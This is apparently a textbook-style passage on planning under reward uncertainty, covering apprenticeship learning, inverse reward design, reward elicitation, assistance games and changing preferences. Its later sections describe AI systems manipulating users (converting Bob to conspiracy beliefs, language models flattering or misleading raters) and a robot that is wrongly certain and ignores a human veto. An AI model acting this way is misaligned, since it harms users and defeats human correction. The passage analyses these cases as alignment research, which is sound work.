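Their algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which this policy does badly compared with the expert, and repeats. The final policy is to pick one of the computed policies at random and follow it throughout. The number of rounds and the number of demonstrations both grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. The case with 100 features needs about 60,000 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis would lower Abbeel and Ng's figure too, so this gain comes from the proof, not the method.

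The algorithm can also run without an expert, and then it returns the maximin policy. The worst-case choice of weights puts all the weight on the feature with the smallest total, so this policy makes the smallest total as large as possible.

Both guarantees compare the program with the expert, not with the best policy. If the expert's own regret is 5, a program that comes within 1 of the expert may have a regret of 6.

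#### A missing feature

The guarantee fails if the list of features omits something that matters. Suppose the only features are time and fuel, and an expert lorry driver makes equal numbers of day and night trips, taking the fast road past a hospital by day and a detour at night. A program that takes the detour by day and the fast road at night uses the same total time and fuel, so the distance e is zero even though its lorries wake the patients every night.

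The demonstrations showed the missing concern, since the driver avoided the hospital whenever it mattered. Reducing them to total time and fuel discarded that information. A program that copied the driver's choice in each situation would have kept the night detour if its description of the situation included the hour.

Syed and Schapire's bound allows for a true reward that no weighting of the listed features matches exactly. If the best weighting is off by up to r at any step, the guarantee weakens by 2·r/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor, the same amount as for a learned reward with errors of that size. With g = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 20, an r of 0.5 weakens the guarantee by 20, the full range of returns, leaving no guarantee.

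### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and co-authors proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers are more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment where they tested it. The probability grows exponentially with the return that this behaviour earns under the intended reward. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over intended rewards from the written one.

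Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps with grass and paths but no lava, and writes a reward of −1 per step with no term for lava. This reward would have worked equally well on the test maps whatever the designer thought of lava, so seeing it leaves the agent's beliefs about lava unchanged. On a new map, the robot can take 6 steps across a lava square or 10 steps around it.

| Intended reward for the lava square | Value of crossing | Value of going around |
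|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | 14 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the written reward crosses. A maximin robot goes around, because its worst case is then −10 instead of −26. A robot that minimises its maximum regret crosses, because its largest regret is 16 if it crosses and 24 if it goes around. This rule gives missed gains as much weight as danger. If the designer rules out the last row, the minimax regret robot also goes around, so the result depends heavily on which candidate rewards are in the set.

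Hadfield-Menell and co-authors tested worst-case planning on small simulated maps of this kind. The agent that took the written reward literally often crossed lava, while the agent that planned for the worst of several rewards drawn from the distribution did so much less often. This maximin planning depends on where each reward's zero is set, so they had to measure the candidate rewards against a common reference point, such as the behaviour seen in the test environment.

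The method has no regret bound, and it makes the robot cautious about everything new. If the unfamiliar square were harmless gravel, the robot would still walk four extra steps. The robot also has to distinguish lava from grass and paths. If its sensors put lava and paths in the same category, its distribution contains no reward that treats them differently.

### Exploring before the goal is known

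A planner may also have to prepare before anyone specifies a goal. In reward-free exploration, which Chi Jin and co-authors introduced in 2020, an agent explores an environment without any reward and must then plan well for whatever reward it is given.

Their method finds, for each state, a policy that reaches the state about as often as any policy could. The agent follows a random mixture of these policies, records what each action leads to, and builds a model by counting the outcomes. When someone supplies a reward, the agent plans in this model. Errors in the model matter only in states a policy might reach, and the agent has collected data in all of those states. If no policy reaches a state more than once in 10,000 attempts, a mistake there lowers the return by at most 1/10,000 of the maximum.

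With high probability, the resulting policy has a regret of at most e for every reward between 0 and 1 per step. This takes a number of episodes proportional to S²·A·H⁵/e², ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Jin and co-authors also proved that no method can avoid the S² factor. For a single reward known in advance, the number of episodes can grow in proportion to S. In a problem with 1,000 states, exploring for every possible reward may therefore take about 1,000 times as many episodes.

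The guarantee covers only rewards that depend on the recorded states and actions. If a robot's records don't include noise, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover a later request for a quiet route. Exploration also needs its own safeguards, because an agent that tries to reach every state will try to reach those in which it has broken something.

### How questions shrink the bound

A planner doesn't need to prepare for every reward if it can ask which one applies. A planner that uses minimax regret has a worst-case regret of 1 if it picks a single plan, A or B. If one question reveals the true reward, the regret falls to 0. A planner that maximizes expected value, with both rewards equally likely, expects 5.5 without asking. If it asks, it chooses A under reward 1 and B under reward 2 and expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so the answer is worth 0.5. If reward 2 has a probability of only 10%, the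 answer is worth 0.1.

A maximin planner would not ask, even if the penalty for asking were very small. It can guarantee 2 by choosing B without asking, and the answer would not raise that guarantee because reward 2 may be the true one.

#### Choosing the next question

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of that reward's current range. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so a program can instead offer a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The method asks about the reward with the highest score, which is the width of its range multiplied by how often the planner's policy, or the adversary's, takes that action. A range of width 8 for an action taken 0.1 times scores 0.8, while a range of width 2 for an action taken 5 times scores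 10, so the program asks about the narrower range.

On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, this method reduced worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two for each of the 50 unknown rewards. The final ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range left only 16% of that width but reduced regret more slowly, because many of the questions could not affect the choice of policy. With the faster method, the policy was already nearly optimal after 50 questions, and the remaining questions served mainly to prove this.

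Regan and Boutilier also compared the two criteria on a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. The minimax-regret method used questions on about 12% of the rewards and reached almost zero regret within 200 questions. A maximin-based method used questions on about 68% of them and did worse, even when judged by the lowest value it could guarantee.

Regan and Boutilier ran a more realistic test on a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing strength or call a carer, and its reward balances finishing the task against delay and intrusion. They kept under 5% of the nondominated policies in memory, so that each regret calculation took at most a second. While waiting for an answer, the program deleted policies that earlier answers had ruled out and added more useful ones. It needed about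 12 questions to cut the upper bound on regret to a fifth of its starting value and about 60 to find an optimal policy. Without these updates, the bound stalled at about 18%.

Every answer in these simulations was correct. The certificate depends on this because each answer permanently removes rewards from the set. One mistaken "yes" may remove the true reward, and later questions can then bring the certified regret to zero for a policy that is far from optimal.

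#### Questions with unreliable answers

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) allows for wrong answers from the person giving feedback. The agent first explores without a reward, then asks the person whether selected actions are "good" or "bad". Each true reward is 1 or 0, and for every action the person must answer correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

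The program looks for an action on which two possible models of the person's answers disagree strongly, even though they nearly agree on every action already on its list of questions. It adds that action to the list and repeats. These steps don't use the person's answers, so the program can prepare the whole list before the person sees it.

With high probability, the final policy is within any chosen distance e of the optimum after a number of questions proportional to H·D², ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, and D measures how complex the person's answers can be. In a linear model, D grows in proportion to the number of features. For 20 steps and a D of 10, H·D² is 2,000. The amount of exploration depends on e and on how complicated the environment is, but the number of questions does not.

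A more accurate policy needs no more questions because the program only has to decide whether "good" is the more likely answer. If the person is right at least 80% of the time, an estimate of 70% for "good" is as sufficient for that decision as an estimate of 80%, and the learned reward is then exactly 1. The argument fails for actions where the person is equally likely to give either answer. It also defines the true reward by the person's usual answer, so it does not protect any concern that the person regularly overlooks.

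#### Assistance games

In these methods the program decides what to ask, and the person only answers. An assistance game includes the person as a second player. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person may therefore act to teach, for example by demonstrating an inefficient route that makes a preference obvious, and the program can interpret the route as a lesson.

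The robot's uncertainty can also give it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it believes its plan is worth 6 with probability 0.7 and −8 with probability 0.3. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person who may veto it.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.8 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Propose the plan, and the person always judges correctly | 4.2 |
| Propose the plan, and the person is wrong 20% of the time | 2.9 |
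| Propose the plan, and the person is wrong 40% of the time | 1.6 |

A robot that maximises expected value proposes the plan unless it expects the person to be wrong more than about 36% of the time. It also stops asking once it is certain of the plan's value. If it is wrongly certain that the plan is worth 6, a veto has no value to it, so it acts even when the plan is actually worth −8. The robot's choice is optimal on average over its own beliefs, but this does not bound its regret under the person's actual reward.

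### When preferences change

All these methods assume that the person has one true reward and that questions or observations bring the planner closer to it. But people's preferences change, and an AI system may itself change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the person's reward function change along with the state of the world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person might come to have.

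In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At present he would score each showing −100, but after the first one he would become a believer and score each showing +100. Suppose there are 10 steps and showing him nothing always scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step is worth −1,000 by his present preferences and +1,000 by a believer's. Always showing them and never showing them each have a worst-case regret of 1,000, and choosing between the two policies by a coin toss lowers it only to 500. Asking Bob cannot reduce it further, because his honest answers before and after becoming a believer would conflict.

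Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose for such cases.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
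| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping the person develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Still allows manipulation that pays at once, and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
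| ParetoUD | All of them, and each must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Under the real-time objective, converting Bob scores −100 once and then +100 nine times, a total of 800, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective. They say the usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

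Relying on initial preferences would protect Bob, but it can harm others. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek strongly wants to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it and score every step of that life −10. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. His preferences change along the way, even though the objective does not reward the system for changing them.

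A shorter planning horizon reduces some kinds of influence and worsens others. Converting Bob takes three steps to produce a reward, so a system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to do it. Clickbait gets a click immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead chooses it and one with a longer horizon avoids it.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, resembles the apprenticeship guarantee but uses inaction instead of the expert as the baseline. The system may influence people only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function they might come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other policy can beat under some of these reward functions without doing worse under others. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. A tutor that changes a student's interests would also fail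 if, without the tutor, the student might have come to dislike those new interests.

The mathematics does not distinguish the tutor's influence from the conspiracy feed's. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable, so someone has to judge which changes in preferences are legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A planner could still prove that a policy passes the ParetoUD test, but the proof would need a complete list of the preferences a person might come to have and a definition of inaction. For a therapy chatbot that someone already relies on, inaction could mean sending no more messages or the person never having used the chatbot.
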